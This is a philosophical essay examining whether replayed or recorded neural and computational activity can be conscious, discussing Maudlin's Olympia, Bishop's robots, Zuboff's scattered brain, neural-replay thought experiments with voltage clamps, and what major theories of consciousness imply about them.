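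Maudlin thinks Olympia lacks a connection between what she does and what she could do. In a brain, the active neurons also help determine how it would respond to a different input. In Olympia, the arm carries out all the activity, and the idle copies of Klara supply all the alternatives. He compares the copies to still frames of film, each preserving one moment of Klara's operation, and the passing arm to a projector's light.

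To give up materialism, Marchal must show that no physical base for consciousness is adequate. Olympia shows less, because it counts only against combining computationalism with one particular base.

### Does Olympia compute?

Several of Maudlin's critics deny that Olympia runs the program in the sense that matters. Barnes argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) that a system computes only if its input is an active cause of its activity. When Klara finds a full trough, the water helps to cause what she does next. Olympia's arm empties the same trough because its builder put a rod there, and it would have moved the same way if the trough had been empty.

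Barnes asks for an active cause, so it would not be enough for a defender of Maudlin to say that the water has a role because the wrong level would have moved a float and stopped the arm. That describes only what the water would have done. Similarly, a guard who sleeps through a quiet night did not cause the quiet, even if he is the reason a burglary would have failed.

Barnes's condition is compatible with computationalism but requires a stricter definition of computation. Matching Klara on every possible tape is no longer enough, since the actual steps must also have the right causes. This requirement seems reasonable. A computationalist already needs to look at methods as well as results to avoid attributing a toothache to Block's machine, and Maudlin wants computational and causal structure to go together.

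Colin Klein reaches a similar verdict by a different argument in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). Turing described O-machines, which can consult an "oracle" that supplies answers without computing them. Klein counts a machine that merely reproduces a fixed series of changes as an O-machine, even if it would have behaved like an ordinary Turing machine in other circumstances. He distinguishes the two kinds by where someone could intervene. In Klara, we could alter a basic operation, such as a change of state, and the later steps would follow from the altered one. The arm instead delivers a finished series, much as an oracle would.

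Klein holds that Olympia still computes, but with a different architecture, so she does not threaten arguments about Turing machines. Standish takes the point to be that an oracle's output is not the sort of computation that consciousness might supervene on. The reply works only for a computationalist who thinks that architecture matters. Someone who defines a program purely by its table of states and responses has no grounds for treating Klara and Olympia differently.

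In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle objects that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and the actual computations. One could develop this objection by saying that the algorithm covers all the alternatives, while an experience such as a toothache depends only on the computation that takes place. Unused alternatives would then be irrelevant to the experience.

A dispositional theory of implementation could give the same result. It ties the activity of computing to changes in the material that carries out the computation. On this theory, a machine can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. If someone removed every gear that Klara does not use on this tape, she would still be running the program. Rust in an unused corner could not affect her, and the computationalist could keep activity supervenience.

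An AND gate that receives (1,1) uses its disposition to output 1 for that input, but an OR gate and a plain wire have the same disposition. If we ignore everything a machine would have done with other inputs, we may therefore be unable to say which program it is running. A defender of ignoring those other inputs would have to distinguish the gates by how their parts produced the output, and so would again be relying on causes.

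### Bishop's robots

Others have argued against computationalism from unused alternatives, with simpler machines than Olympia. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, starts from a machine of Turing's, a wheel that moves to the next of three positions every second unless someone applies a brake. With the brake off, it goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. A counter that runs from 1 to 6 can match this sequence if 1 and 4 stand for the first position, 2 and 5 for the second, and 3 and 6 for the third.

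Following Putnam, Bishop claims that almost any physical object passes through enough distinct states to serve as the counter. Once we fix a robot's input, its program also follows a single path, which we can match to the states of a rock. If going through the right computational states were enough for experience, the rock would have the robot's experiences. Bishop expects us to reject this conclusion and therefore to reject computationalism.

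The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the rock, unlike the robot, lacks counterfactual sensitivity. To answer him, Bishop imagines a robot, R1, that looks at a red square and repeatedly reports its colour. At each branch in R1's program, an engineer deletes the alternative that the robot never uses, until what remains is a second robot, R2, that can only follow a fixed sequence. If R1 sees red and R2 sees nothing, then at some point the experience must have changed because the engineer deleted instructions that the robot was never going to follow.

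Chalmers might say that R2, unlike R1, is insensitive to its input. Bishop answers that a fault could make R1 insensitive too. If R1's camera broke and its image memory permanently held a picture of a red square, R1 would report red whatever stood in front of it, but we would not conclude that it had stopped having experiences.

The case of the broken camera shows that experience does not require sensitivity to the outside world, as dreams already suggested, but not that experience can survive the loss of *all* sensitivity. The robot's later internal states still depend on its earlier ones, and a different picture in its memory would have led to a different report.

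The gradual deletion is more persuasive, but it shows less than Bishop needs. Even if deleting unused instructions makes no difference, the remaining machine has parts that still drive one another through the recorded path. A rock has no parts that correspond to the robot's memory or processor, only a series of states we have paired with the robot's after the fact. Someone could therefore accept that the clockwork robot sees red but deny that the rock does.

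*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, presents Bishop's case as a dilemma. If computation requires little or no causal structure, whether something computes depends too much on the observer to explain consciousness. The talk treats a strongly causal notion of computation as much more plausible. The deletion argument matters because it is meant to work against that notion too.

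### If the alternatives happen elsewhere

Maudlin assumes that the unused copies of Klara are physically inert. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the multiverse. Standish points out that, if this is true, in some branches a trough holds the wrong amount of water and a copy of Klara starts to run. Even a program with no inputs would encounter errors and noise in some branches. We could then no longer call the copies inert.

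This does distinguish O from O′. In the branches where a chain pulls out a wooden block, a copy of Klara runs in O but jams in O′, so the total activity across the multiverse is different. This would also distinguish a computation from a recording, because a recording would play unchanged in branches where the circumstances differed.

But the reply preserves the wording of activity supervenience better than the idea behind it. The thesis was appealing because a toothache at noon seems to depend on what is going on in the sufferer at noon. If what goes on in other branches also counts, a toothache here depends on events that have no effect on anything here, which is at least as strange as letting it depend on a piece of metal a few centimetres away.

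Standish thinks that computationalism and physical supervenience are compatible in a multiverse, but he does not think this rescues ordinary materialism. A multiverse would be large enough to contain every possible human experience, and he accepts Marchal's separate argument that in such a universe the underlying hardware explains nothing about the physics we observe. He concludes that matter would still lose its explanatory role.

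### Activity or the whole structure

A more direct response is to reject activity supervenience. An Everything List post, *Re: Implementation*, accepts that Maudlin's supervenience thesis is probably true of human brains but calls it clearly false of Olympia. Its author thinks the thesis fails because of the great lengths Maudlin goes to in building her.

Maudlin's argument does not prevent a materialist from agreeing. O′ contains pieces of metal that O does not, a rusty chain differs physically from a sound one, and an AND gate has different wiring from an OR gate. If consciousness supervenes on the whole physical structure, including the parts that do nothing, then O and O′ have different physical bases and may have different experiences. Maudlin's three claims cannot all be true, but sufficiency, necessity and physicalism can all be true together.

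Maudlin anticipates this move and thinks it does not solve the puzzle. Even if we include the metal in the supervenience base, we have not explained how something that touches nothing could end a toothache. He is right that supervenience is not an explanation. But the same objection applies to activity, since he admits that nobody understands how nerve impulses produce toothaches.

Maudlin's evidence for activity supervenience is weaker than it looks. Stimulating part of a brain can cause immediate pain, and electrical recordings show that different kinds of mental activity go with different kinds of brain activity. Because the activity changes in these cases while the structure stays nearly the same, they show that activity matters but don't rule out that idle structure matters too. Integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, implies that inactive neurons can contribute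 to an experience.

Maudlin also argues that computationalists rely on activity supervenience themselves when they ask how it could matter whether neurons or silicon chips carry the brain's signals. This seems unfair, because in the version he quotes from Zenon Pylyshyn, each chip has the same input-output function as the neuron it replaces. The chips therefore preserve what the brain would do with other inputs as well as what it actually does, and a computationalist can appeal to both.

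Computationalists have reasons independent of Olympia for requiring that idle parts count. They need the requirement to distinguish AND from OR, and to avoid saying that a rock runs every program. This makes it principled as an account of computation. But they lack an independent reason to think that *experience* depends on the same facts, and the view that it does has an awkward consequence.

Suppose a technician sits beside O′, ready to pull out the metal if a float ever moves. Olympia would then respond correctly to every tape again, but only while he is awake. If having a toothache requires that ability, hers depends on him too. A computationalist can reply that the technician is not part of Olympia, but then needs a rule for deciding which idle things are parts, and the metal is no more connected to the arm than he is.

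Requiring the right causes, as Barnes does, avoids this difficulty by making the technician, the metal and the rust irrelevant, because none of them causes anything during the run. It also shows that "activity" can mean only the pattern of states, as Kellett understood it, or can also include which states caused which.

| What fixes experience | An unused connection is cut | Olympia's copies are jammed | A recording replaces the original process |
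|---|---|---|---|
| The pattern of states | No difference allowed | No difference allowed | No difference allowed |
| The states and what caused them | No difference allowed | No difference allowed | Difference allowed |
| The whole physical structure | Difference allowed | Difference allowed | Difference allowed |

The middle row fits most people's judgements best, though Malebranche's world, where God produces every state directly, remains a problem for it.

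### A recording with brains in reserve

Maudlin applies his argument to the brain by imagining a device that records the firing of every neuron and makes two identical recordings of one person's brain. Researchers would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. He then supposes that, between the two recordings, someone cut a connection that played no part in the activity recorded either time. According to Maudlin, a computationalist must admit that the person may have been conscious the first time and not the second.

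That overstates the problem a little. Whole-structure supervenience allows a difference in experience but does not require one, and a brain that has lost one unused connection still runs almost the same program. The problem is worse if surgeons cut all the unused connections. The two surveys would still match, and the computationalist would have to say that we cannot tell from a complete record of firings whether the brain was conscious.

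Olympia also suggests a way to improve the replay of Bogart's neurons. Suppose the replay lasts a minute and moves to a new state every millisecond. For each of the 60,000 states, engineers build an artificial copy of Bogart's brain and pause it in that state. If Bergman forgets her line, the copy paused in the replay's current state starts up, takes control of the body and helps her. If she remembers it, the replay runs to the end and none of the copies does anything.

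This device would respond to every situation as Bogart would have. Anyone whose only reason for denying that the replay was conscious was that it could not respond must now withdraw the objection. Yet during a normal performance, the only change is that 60,000 idle brains are standing by.

We can imagine the same arrangement in a cinema, where *Casablanca* plays while Bogart waits behind the screen, ready to step out and answer if anyone in the audience speaks. Nobody does. Bogart has his own experiences, but his presence gives us no reason to think that the film has begun to feel anything. When we object that a film cannot answer us, we seem to mean that whatever is producing the performance cannot answer, and a substitute waiting behind the screen does not change that.

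## Replaying recorded activity in neurons, and what theories of consciousness say

Marchal's film played on glass, and Maudlin's arm moved along a row of water troughs. Anyone who thinks consciousness needs living tissue can dismiss both devices because neither contains any. Other writers have therefore imagined a replay in real neurons, usually the same ones that produced the original experience. Such a replay has the right material and goes through the right states. Of the five reasons for denying that a film is conscious, the main ones left are that the replay cannot respond to anything new and that its neurons no longer drive one another.

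### Zuboff's scattered brain

In *The Story of a Brain* (1981), Arnold Zuboff tells of a rich young man whose body is rotting, except for his nervous system. His scientist friends put his brain in a nutrient bath and connect it to a machine that can make its neurons fire in any pattern. They find out which patterns pleasant situations produce in other people and induce those patterns in him. They all accept what they call the neural theory of experience, according to which the activity of a man's brain determines what he experiences. If they are right, he can enjoy the experience of looking through a hole in a frozen pond while his brain stays in the bath.

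One night a drunken watchman stumbles, plunges his arm into the bath and splits the brain in two. Many impulses normally cross between the hemispheres, so the friends think of joining the halves by wires, and then by radio, but either link would delay the impulses slightly and spoil the pattern. One of them then thinks of putting a cartridge on the cut surface of each half to play, at the right moments, exactly the impulses that the other half would have sent. The halves then need no link, so the friends can keep them in separate laboratories. Since neither half now affects the other, the friends see no reason to run both on the same day.

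Ten centuries later, people have divided the brain so many times that each neuron lies in its own bath, and billions of volunteers across the galaxy each fire one neuron on schedule. They have also gone back to firing the neurons in the right order, without asking why order should matter more than the conditions they have dropped.

A friend called Cassander objects to these changes from the start. He accepts that the machine can produce the pattern without the usual causes, but suggests that the experience may also require the neurons to be close together or to affect one another. The others reply that nothing in a neuron registers what made it fire. They add that if they connected the brain to a mouth, it would tell them how much fun the young man was having.

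Neither reply is good. The first has the same weakness as Marchal's point that no gate in Alice's brain could detect where its signal came from. The second fails because the schedule would make the mouth praise the pond whether or not anyone was enjoying the view.

The project collapses when a volunteer called Spoilar takes these replies seriously. He has just replaced a worn-out neuron with a fresh one of the same type, as everyone occasionally does. It occurs to him that one neuron could fire in place of every neuron of its type. If order doesn't matter either, a single firing of each type would be enough for every possible experience. But then his own experiences might need nothing more, including those from which he learned about brains, so the neural theory of experience would undermine the evidence for it.

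A believer in the theory can stop before this point. A pattern of firing is a pattern in time, so she has a reason to keep the order and timing even if she no longer requires closeness or causal connection. She must then accept that a young man spread across the galaxy is enjoying a pond, which is very strange but does not undermine physiology.

*Minds and Material Composition* describes a tidier version, the "de-integrated brain", in which a central controller fires each neuron through a separate filament and no neuron affects any other. The paper compares this sort of arrangement to the bulbs on a theatre marquee, where a light can seem to run round the edge although no bulb lights the next. Anyone who says the de-integrated brain has the original experience must hold that experience is like the moving light, which needs only the right flashes at the right times.

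### Recording and replaying a green light

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, presented a version of Zuboff's story based on laboratory methods. Neurons signal by brief electrical pulses called action potentials, and a neuron "fires" when it produces one. A voltage clamp is an amplifier that measures the voltage across a neuron's membrane and injects whatever current will hold that voltage at a chosen value. If the chosen values come from an earlier recording, the clamp makes the neuron fire exactly as it did before. Researchers have done this at the giant synapse of the squid. When they replayed a recorded pulse into one cell, the next cell's response was "virtually indistinguishable" from its response to the original pulse.

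The thought experiment puts a clamp on every neuron in a woman's brain:

1. She sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while the equipment records every action potential in her brain.
2. The clamps play the recording back into the same neurons and override anything else that would affect them. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button again.
3. The researchers have replaced the receptors at her synapses with ones that light can block. They switch on the light, and her neurons can no longer affect one another, but the clamps keep every neuron firing on schedule. She presses the button.
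4. A surgeon cuts her visual cortex free and then removes it, without killing the tissue. The clamps go on playing the recording to both parts of her brain. Further cuts would eventually leave single neurons lying in different countries.

After each change, Gidon and colleagues ask whether she still sees green. They start from the hypothesis that the firing of neurons causes consciousness, which is close to activity supervenience with action potentials as the activity. Whatever the answer, it has a price:

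| Where her experience stops | What follows |
|---|---|
| When the replay takes over | The same firing can occur with and without the experience |
| When light blocks the synapses | Processes at the synapses matter, although they no longer affect any firing |
| When the surgeon cuts the cortex free | The scalpel removed something that blocking every synapse had left |
| When the cortex leaves her head | The distance between neurons matters |
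| Nowhere | Neurons scattered across the world can see green |

The answer that requires us to give up the least is that her experience stops when the replay takes over. Gidon and colleagues say that this challenges a widely held intuition in neuroscience, but we would have to reject only the claim that neurons' firing is enough by itself for consciousness. Her brain could still produce her consciousness through its neurons' effects on one another.

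The claim that her experience stops when light blocks the synapses is also less arbitrary than it looks. Under the clamps, a neuron that fires still releases chemicals that open channels in the next neuron, and the clamp then has to cancel the resulting current. Most of this physical activity ends when the light goes on. Gidon and colleagues reply that we could also record the chemistry, or the activity of glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and ask the same questions about a replay that included it. They seem right, because a controller that drove every receptor on schedule would restore the missing activity without letting any neuron affect another. We would then still have to choose whether experience depends on the activity or on what causes it.

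*The Neural Replay Thought Experiment*, a preprint that extends the case, asks whether intelligence, as well as consciousness, survives these changes. The question seems easier to answer for intelligence, because the clamped brain presses the button without working anything out, just as Block's machine replied without thinking. Someone who believes that the woman still sees green therefore has to accept that experience can survive in a brain that has stopped solving problems.

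### Where people draw the line

The neuroscientist Anna Schapiro polled her Twitter followers on a similar series of cases, and SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *How much can we change the causality of the brain* (2022) gives the results. In her version, you wave to yourself in a mirror for 30 seconds, and the equipment then replays your neurons' firing. 70% thought you would see yourself waving during the replay. This fell to 28% when the synapses were blocked, and to 24% when the neurons were in laboratories around the world. In the last case, the laboratories get their time zones wrong, so the neurons fire in the wrong order, and 11% still thought you would see yourself waving.

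An informal poll of one scientist's followers doesn't show what people in general think, let alone what is true. Still, the biggest drop is interesting because it comes when the synapses stop working, even though the clamps have already made them useless for producing the next firing. Some respondents may have been thinking of the chemistry, and others may not have noticed that a clamp overrides a neuron's inputs. One commenter on the post expected the replay to produce chaos because the brain's own activity would continue underneath it. That would be a serious problem if the neurons were only stimulated, but a clamp also suppresses every firing that is not in the recording.

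The blogger himself would stop calling the replay an experience once the synapses no longer work, because of their role in memory. While they work, the replay may leave traces, and you might later remember having waved twice. Once they stop working, the replay can neither draw on your memories nor add to them, and afterwards you would seem to have blacked out. He doubts that something should be called an experience if it cannot change you.

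This sets too strict a requirement for experience. The anaesthetised patients who signalled pain did not remember the commands afterwards, but few of us would conclude that they had felt nothing. An inability to recognise anything *during* the replay would be stronger evidence against experience. But the recording includes whatever firing accompanied recognition the first time, so someone who thinks the firing is enough will say that recognition occurs again.

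The blogger's other complaint, that no test could show the woman was conscious, is harder to answer, because the recording fixes her reports, behaviour and brain scans in advance. A later memory would not settle the question either, since, as another commenter suggested, a replay that altered her synapses might only have implanted a false memory. Gidon and colleagues call their experiment a "decisive strategy" for finding out whether activity or cause and effect matters for consciousness. It might decide the question if we had some independent sign of experience, but pressing the button is not one, since she would press it whether or not she was conscious.

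Researchers might have to act on an answer if they wanted to study agony by replaying its neural activity in an animal's brain. Gidon and colleagues point out that if activity is enough for experience, the animal suffers each time and the experiment is cruel. If experience also requires cause and effect between neurons, the animal feels nothing during a whole-brain replay, even while it screams.

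### A clamp that does nothing

The same three researchers later simulated a replay in *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025). The simulated subject's visual cortex has five artificial neurons, each of which receives signals from three of the others. Two input nodes connect the cortex to a light sensor. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node, and only one neuron fires. The network stands in for whatever computation a computationalist believes is sufficient for seeing green, since nobody thinks that five simulated neurons see anything.

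A replay can overwrite these neurons' voltages regardless of what they are doing, or, like a real voltage clamp, it can monitor them and correct only their departures from the recording. With the second method, when the subject saw red during a replay of the green recording, the clamps supplied only the input from the missing node. When the subject saw green, the clamps injected no current, and the neurons drove one another exactly as they would have with the clamps off. Even so, the network could no longer have responded to red light in its usual way.

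Gidon and colleagues call such a clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it removes what the network would have done in other circumstances without changing what it actually does. It is like the surgeon's device, which never has to intervene because it holds a correct list of the man's future brain states. They argue that a computationalist must say the clamp alters the subject's computation and so may alter or abolish her experience, even though the network's activity stays the same.

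They compare it to a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a device in a man's brain would force him to commit a crime if he changed his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle, and Frankfurt held him responsible. If the device were a counterfactual eraser, a computationalist might have to blame a man who acted voluntarily but was no longer conscious.

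A computationalist can deny that an idle clamp alters the computation. Gidon and colleagues show that the subject's organisation has changed by presenting red light, which no longer produces the usual states. But we still call a wine glass fragile when it is wrapped in padding that stops it from breaking, because the padding only keeps the glass from showing its fragility. Similarly, each neuron under an idle clamp would still respond to its inputs in its own way if the clamp did not prevent it, and the neurons are still driving one another. This defence fails for a replay that overwrites the voltages, because the neurons' inputs then no longer produce their firing.

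Noise in living brains raises another difficulty for the argument. A brain that saw the same green light twice would not fire identically both times, so Gidon and colleagues accept that a clamp would have to undo the new noise and put back the recorded noise. In a real brain, the clamp would therefore almost always change the neurons' activity. The paradox needs a clamp that changes nothing, which would take either a noiseless simulation or an enormous coincidence. An argument against a claim about all possible systems can use such a case, but the case is then less like an experiment that neuroscientists might one day perform.

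*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for computationalists, under which an alternative course of events counts only if a component active in the actual run carries it. The paper uses this rule to exclude both a replayed trace, which has too few alternatives, and Olympia, whose alternatives lie in idle machinery. Excluding both with one condition is an advantage. It is less clear how the rule applies to the counterfactual eraser. The clamp injects nothing, which suggests we should ignore it, but it constantly measures every neuron's voltage, so it is not idle in the way a disconnected spare part is.

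### How near real recordings come

Larval zebrafish are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record the activity of individual cells across the whole brain. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in one six-day-old fish for about two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other displays. The fish's neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. A sheet of laser light swept through the transparent brain, and a camera recorded the glow.

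Each image of the whole brain took 914 milliseconds, whereas an action potential lasts about one millisecond. If one neuron made another fire a few milliseconds later, both firings would contribute to the same image, which would not show which came first. The glow is also an indirect sign of firing. Two hours of such images contain about 565 million measurements (7,879 per neuron), but they do not provide a list of action potentials that clamps could replay.

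Recordings in mice capture more neurons but a smaller share of the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, put the largest calcium recordings at about one million neurons of the cortex. That is under 2% of the roughly 70 million neurons in a mouse. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a 2022 review, gives a rate of roughly two images a second for a recording on that scale. Animals that can move about are harder to record. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCAM*, report imaging more than 9,000 neurons at once across both hemispheres of freely moving mice.

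Other methods can detect single action potentials but reach fewer cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, electrodes can record several thousand neurons at once, and optical measurements of voltage can record tens of thousands. No method has yet captured every action potential in even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain.

Playback is less advanced. Gidon and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which Liu and colleagues used light to reactivate neurons that had been active when mice formed a frightening memory. The mice froze, as frightened mice do, in a place where nothing bad had happened to them. This comes close to a replay, but the light activated the cells together, without reproducing when each had fired. Freezing is also a cruder sign of experience than a report.

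Blind patients have described seeing things, sometimes in colour, when electrodes stimulated their visual cortex. These reports show that artificial stimulation can contribute to an experience, but the electrodes did not replay activity recorded from the patients' own brains, and most of each brain was working normally.

*A theory of neural emulators* (2024) extrapolates from such small interventions and hypothesises that precise enough stimulation could produce any neural state, including those that underlie consciousness. The evidence so far supports this for small groups of neurons in working brains, so we cannot tell from it whether experience would survive if stimulation replaced all the brain's own causes of neural activity.

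Even a perfect record of firing would omit the strengths of the synapses, the types of receptor on each neuron, and the neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond). Researchers can map the wiring with electron microscopes after the animal dies, and Lueckmann's group imaged their fish's brain this way so that others could match its connections to its activity. But these microscopes show little of the brain's chemistry.

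How much these omissions matter depends on what the recording is for. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causal dynamics. Building one requires the synapses and probably much of the chemistry, since a record of what neurons did is often not enough to work out how they would respond to something else. Replaying 30 seconds of activity requires neither, because the clamps drive the neurons in place of the synapses. The missing details are mostly those that distinguish a working brain from a recording of one. If consciousness depends on them, recording more neurons will not supply them.

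### What the theories imply

Few theorists of consciousness wrote with whole-brain replay in mind, so other people have inferred most of the theories' implications for it. The table covers a replay in which the clamps override the neurons but leave the brain in one piece.

| View | Does the woman see green? | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational invariance | The principle does not guarantee it | Inferred from Chalmers's principle |
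| Global workspace theory | Disputed | Gidon and colleagues find nothing to rule it out; the theory's definition of access suggests otherwise |
| Integrated information theory | No | Inferred by Gidon and colleagues |
| Searle's biological naturalism | Perhaps | Inferred by Gidon and colleagues |
| Electromagnetic field theories | Yes, if the field is the same | Inferred by Gidon and colleagues |
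| Intrinsic computational functionalism | No | Stated for replayed traces in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* |

### Organisational invariance and fading qualia

Chalmers holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experience, whatever they are made of. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, including how each part would respond to inputs it never receives.

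Chalmers defended this principle in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. Suppose that surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. If he felt nothing once all the neurons were replaced, his experience must have either vanished when a single chip was added or faded along the way. Sudden disappearance seems implausible, since one chip is such a small change. If his experience faded, then at some stage a bright green light looked dull to him but he sincerely insisted that it was bright. He would be reasoning properly but mistaken about almost everything he felt. Chalmers thinks this is possible in principle but very unlikely, so he concludes that the experience would not have faded.

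The chips preserve cause and effect but not the living tissue, and the clamps do the reverse. The principle covers only systems with the same organisation, and a clamped brain does not have the organisation it had during the recording. The principle therefore does not imply that the woman sees green or that she sees nothing.

The fading argument is more useful here than the principle. Suppose that the clamps control only her visual cortex. The rest of her brain works normally and receives the same signals as before, so she says, and sincerely believes, that she sees a bright green light. If the clamps had made her experience fade, she would be in the position that Chalmers finds so unlikely. Anyone persuaded by his argument about chips therefore has some reason to think that her experience survives a *partial* replay, even though the clamped part has lost its organisation.

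The argument weakens as more of her neurons are clamped. Once the clamps control the neurons she uses to form judgements, it is no longer clear that she is judging anything, and a system without sincere beliefs cannot be sincerely mistaken. So the argument doesn't show that a full replay is conscious. A defender of the replay would have to say when consciousness stopped, which is uncomfortable, but someone who thinks her vision survives when only her visual cortex is clamped faces a similar question.

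The same case counts against a test that Gidon and colleagues suggest. They argue that if consciousness requires cause and effect between neurons, then once a prosthesis controls enough of the visual cortex, adding electrodes would make a patient's vision worse. But if the electrodes reproduced the normal activity exactly, the rest of her brain would receive the normal signals, and she would describe normal vision even if her experience had faded.

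### Global workspace theory

On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and we become conscious of a piece of information when the brain broadcasts it widely among them. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe a network of neurons with long connections that amplifies one representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. In their sense, we are conscious of something when the information has entered this workspace and become available for report, reasoning and flexible control.

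Gidon and colleagues think that a replay need not conflict with the theory. The recording contains the whole broadcast, including the sudden spread of activity that marks its start, and the clamps reproduce all of it. They expect the theory's supporters to be more sceptical when light blocks the synapses, but find nothing in the theory that would prevent a disconnected or scattered brain from being conscious.

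This reading treats the broadcast as a pattern of firing. The word "available" in Dehaene and Naccache's definition suggests otherwise. Information is available for reasoning only if it could affect what the woman concludes, and in a fully clamped brain no information can. Her hand presses the button, but the information about the light does not cause the movement. By their definition, then, the replay seems to lack consciousness of the green light. Dehaene and Naccache do not draw this conclusion themselves, and the blogger who reported Schapiro's poll suspects Dehaene would say that a theory about ordinary brains does not cover this case.

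The definition also concerns what philosophers call access consciousness. Someone could accept everything the theory says about access and still believe that the replay feels like something, if they think that seeing green can feel like something even when the information isn't available for any use. The theory implies an answer about experience only if we add that experience requires access, as many of its supporters would.

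### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi and his colleagues developed, identifies consciousness with the causal powers that a system's parts have over one another. It uses a quantity called Φ (phi) to measure how far these powers form a unified whole. Calculating Φ requires the system's transition probability matrix, a table of how likely each possible next state is, given each possible present state. The system's actual change from one state to the next corresponds to only one entry in this table.

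Take two neurons, *a* and *b*, where *b* fires at the next moment if and only if *a* fires now. Suppose that *a* is silent. Three different conditions are possible:

| Condition of the pair | Chance that *b* fires next if *a* fires | Chance that *b* fires next if *a* is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons intact | 1 | 0 |
| Connection disabled | 0 | 0 |
| A clamp makes *b* fire | 1 | 1 |

Neither neuron fires in the first two conditions. When the connection is intact, the silence of *a* still makes a difference to *b*, because *b* would have fired if *a* had, but when the connection is disabled, nothing *a* does can affect *b*. This is why the theory treats inactive and disabled neurons differently. Gidon and colleagues note that a brain could have a high Φ while every neuron was silent, provided that each could still affect the others.

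In the third condition the two chances are again equal, so *a* does not affect *b*. Clamping every neuron removes such effects throughout the brain at once. Gidon and colleagues infer that on this theory the woman loses consciousness as soon as the replay starts, before anyone blocks a synapse. In a later paper, they extend this conclusion to the clamp that injects no current, since it removes the same possibilities from the table.

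That verdict depends on treating the clamps as an external constraint on the network. Gidon and colleagues justify this by pointing out that the clamps react far faster than neurons and respond to tiny changes in voltage, whereas neurons affect one another by firing or not firing. If the clamps counted as part of the system, we would have to calculate Φ for the neurons and equipment together, and the answer might be different.

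It is odd that an idle clamp should end an experience, or that Olympia's untouched bits of metal should end a toothache. This is awkward for a computationalist, because the clamp leaves everything the brain does unchanged. Integrated information theory doesn't claim that experience depends on what a brain does. On that theory the clamp changes what the brain is, so Gidon and colleagues accept that their paradox is no formal objection to it. The theory is consistent here, but that is not evidence that it is true. Someone who finds it incredible that a device could remove her experience without affecting a single neuron has a reason to doubt the theory.

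### Views that require living tissue

The philosopher John Searle held that brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, much as stomachs digest food. He remarked that a computer simulation of digestion would not digest a pizza. This objection to consciousness in computers has less force against a replay in neurons. Gidon and colleagues conclude that Searle's view does not settle whether a replay would be conscious. If the relevant power lies in how an action potential travels along a nerve fibre, for instance, the replay keeps it, because a pulse set off by a clamp travels along the fibre like any other.

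They then use the comparison with digestion to argue in favour of the replay. If we record every muscle contraction and enzyme release in a stomach and replay them in the same stomach, it will digest a pizza. A replayed heart will pump blood, even if its cells no longer trigger one another. They ask why the brain should be the only organ whose work a replay cannot do.

The answer may be that these organs act on something else. Digestion is what happens to the pizza, which breaks down no matter what made the enzymes flow. Other processes consist partly of the effects their participants have on one another. If engineers used a recording of two people's conversation to move their mouths, every word would be the same, but the people would not be conversing, because neither would be answering the other. We don't know whether seeing green is more like digestion or more like a conversation. The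 comparison with the stomach assumes that it is more like digestion, so the comparison cannot be used to establish that.

Electromagnetic field theories, which tie consciousness to the field that the brain's activity produces, give a more definite answer. On Gidon and colleagues' reading, the woman continues to see green during the replay and after light has blocked her synapses, as long as the relevant field stays the same. Her experience may change when the surgeon removes the visual cortex, because moving the tissue changes the field. These theories therefore provide a reason to deny that Zuboff's scattered brain has the experience, without appealing to causation between neurons. But that reason applies only while the tissue is apart. If only the field matters, putting the clamped neurons back together should restore the experience of green, even though they still don't affect one another's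 firing.

Someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue may also care about more than firing. Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience might depend on "natural counterfactuals", meaning how a particular material would respond to changes in conditions such as temperature, pressure or acidity. A brain and a computer can follow the same program in ordinary conditions but respond differently to a rise in temperature. A biological view could use such differences to distinguish neurons from chips without relying on the program. This might not settle the case of the clamped brain, because the clamps fix its voltages but its cells still use oxygen, repair themselves and react to heat. It has lost some natural counterfactuals and kept others, so a supporter of this view would have to say which ones matter before saying whether the woman still sees green.

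## Repeated, static and accidental records

Suppose a detailed enough recording of a brain can carry experience. A laboratory records every neuron of a man who is passing a kidney stone, and later plays one minute of his agony back into the same neurons ten times. How much pain has there been? Is there any pain while nobody is playing the recording? Would it matter if the same record had come about by chance, rather than from a man's brain?

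### Ten replays of one pain

In the thread that LizR started, Standish suggested that there is exactly one sequence of conscious moments, however often someone reruns or replays it. In the message that Bruno Marchal answered, he wrote more firmly that the conscious moment already exists and that making a recording does not change that. On this view, the man had one minute of pain, and the replays add no more pain.

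Anciaux replied that this abandons physical supervenience. If a physical process produces the pain, he argued, it does so each time it runs. Ten identical runs of an ordinary program on the same recorded inputs are still ten runs. The ten replays would therefore add ten more minutes of pain, each exactly like the original.

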